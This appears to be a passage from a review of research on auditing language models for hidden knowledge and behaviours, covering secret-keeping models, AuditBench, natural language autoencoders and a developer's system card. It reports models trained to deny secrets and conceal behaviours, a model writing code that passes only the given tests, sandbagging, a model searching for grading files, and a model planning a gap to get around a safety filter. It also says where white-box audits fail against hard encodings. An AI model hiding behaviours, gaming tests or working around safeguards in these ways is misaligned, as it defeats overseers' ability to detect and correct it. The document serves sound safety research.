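Human teams can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so other researchers have used language models as auditors. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret and to deny knowing it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word. Another answered personal questions as if it knew the user's gender. A third followed an extra instruction in its prompt written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits.

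A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret from one of the secret-keeping model's responses and the output of one tool. It was told what kind of secret to look for. The black-box tools included writing the start of the secret-keeping model's reply for it to finish, and having it write the user's side of the conversation. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts activations from an earlier layer into words the way the model does at its final layer.

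When prompts asked for the secret directly, the black-box tools that supplied part of the text succeeded more than 90% of the time if the secret was the user's gender or the Base64 instruction. White-box tools also helped in these two cases, but less. A model that refuses to answer may not need to represent the secret internally, in which case its activations contain little information about it.

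Almost no method revealed the secret word under direct questioning. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language improved the results. With ordinary questions, which required the models to use their secrets, white-box tools raised the auditor's success in most cases. The same tools gave almost no benefit when applied to the original model, before it had learned a secret, so the signal came from the training.

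In an earlier version of the experiment, white-box tools found the secret word unrealistically easily. The secret-word and gender models had trained on only a few hundred examples, all related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it even when it was irrelevant. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. Success rates on planted secrets can therefore depend heavily on how the models were trained.

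In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by a method that also penalised confessions.

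The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an agent that could hold conversations with the model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the investigation succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 investigations. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
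| None | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with many prompts written by a second model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with many prompts written by a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adding a direction associated with honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

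The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had only imitated evasive answers, raising the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the auditor slightly worse on models whose training penalised confessions. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest.

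Even the modest white-box gain may be somewhat overstated, because Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all from the groups that had only imitated evasive answers. One of their best examples, a model sceptical of AI regulation, is among those 12. The auditor noticed its scepticism in one of 16 investigations without extra tools, eight with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) and 15 with the best black-box tools.

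A tool could also reveal useful evidence without improving the audit. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Petri's summaries drew the agent towards the concerns they raised, such as self-preservation, and away from questions it would otherwise have asked. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never formed the right hypothesis.

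A newer tool describes activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under investigation. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that descriptions can't be checked directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. They are instead judged by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from them.

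Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this tool on the model from the 2025 audit, which had a hidden interest in graders' mistakes. Automated auditors with the tool found the root cause more often than auditors with other tools, and could do so without the training data. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the text, but they usually get the general subject right. Claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

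The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed about half the time. So the description had identified, though imperfectly, something the model used.

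The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. If every description omitted a hidden code that accounted for 1% of the variance, the tool's score would fall by at most one percentage point. Training therefore does little to make the tool describe a small hidden code, particularly one that rarely matters in ordinary text.

### Developers' audits of their own models

Developers have begun to use these tools on models in which nobody deliberately planted anything. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes monitoring activations during training. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features for concepts such as deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. They flagged transcripts in which one of these features was unusually strong, filtered out the uninteresting cases with Claude's help, and read the most worrying ones themselves.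 They never used the features as a direct training signal, which avoids teaching the model to evade them.

In one flagged transcript, the model searched for files that would reveal how its work would be graded. In a case the researchers investigated separately, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model then planned to leave a gap where the user could add the setting later. Features related to evasion and secrecy were active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned neither. But written descriptions of the activations, from an earlier form of the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later published, suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. The researchers concluded that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. Both tools could read the activations, but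 it was still difficult to tell what the readings meant.

Nobody can calculate a success rate for these audits, because nobody knows how many problems there were to find. Researchers can sometimes confirm an individual finding. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, descriptions of its activations suggested that it had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They can't confirm in the same way whether the model has unstated suspicions of being tested. They can only show that the descriptions mention such suspicions more often on artificial tests than on real conversations, and less often when the researchers make the tests more realistic.

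The system card includes one test with a known secret. The researchers gave a model a password in its instructions, told it never to reveal the password, and had another model question it. They ran 50 investigations on each of several Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 kept the password best, but no model was especially reliable over long conversations. The test measures how well a model avoids saying something, and the investigator didn't look at the model's activations.

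*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an independent review of a later card, objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate. Their agreement might therefore reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to natural language autoencoders, which start as copies of the model they describe.

### Harder encodings

None of the researchers in these audits planted anything in an encoding chosen to be hard to compute. Most chose a behaviour or a fact and let training determine how the model represented it. The rules of the sandbagging game also forbade the red team from training models to defeat white-box detectors.

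The Base64 instruction comes closest to a coded secret. Base64 has no key and anyone can reverse it with a published table, although Cywiński and colleagues call the instruction encrypted. The Llama model could already decode some of it before the extra training. The researchers chose an auditor that couldn't read Base64 because the task would otherwise have been trivial. The trained model had to decode the instruction to follow it, and the white-box tools could pick up traces of the decoded version.

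The sandbagging passwords were hard to guess, but the auditors didn't need them because ordinary testing produced the evidence. Without a password, one model underperformed on many of the tests and the other on the hacking exercises. A cryptographic backdoor produces no such evidence until somebody uses it. The signature-based kind can also survive further training, so training on a single correct answer, which worked against sandbagging, may not work against it.

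The audits do provide evidence about behaviour that shows in a model's ordinary output. In AuditBench, ordinary conversation revealed an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. The auditor never looked inside the model, so a harder internal encoding would have made little difference to this result. It would also have made little difference to the three best tools, which all work on text. The main risk would be to white-box tools, whose contribution in AuditBench was small and limited to the easier models.

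None of the 56 models contained a secret that was kept out of the output and stored in an encoding that is hard to compute. The success rates, including the best tool's 58% average, therefore don't measure how often an auditor would find one.

The averages may also be too high for ordinary encodings. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that emerged over all of training might be more spread out. Even without a special encoding, their best tool failed in 42% of investigations, often because the auditor hadn't thought of the right question.
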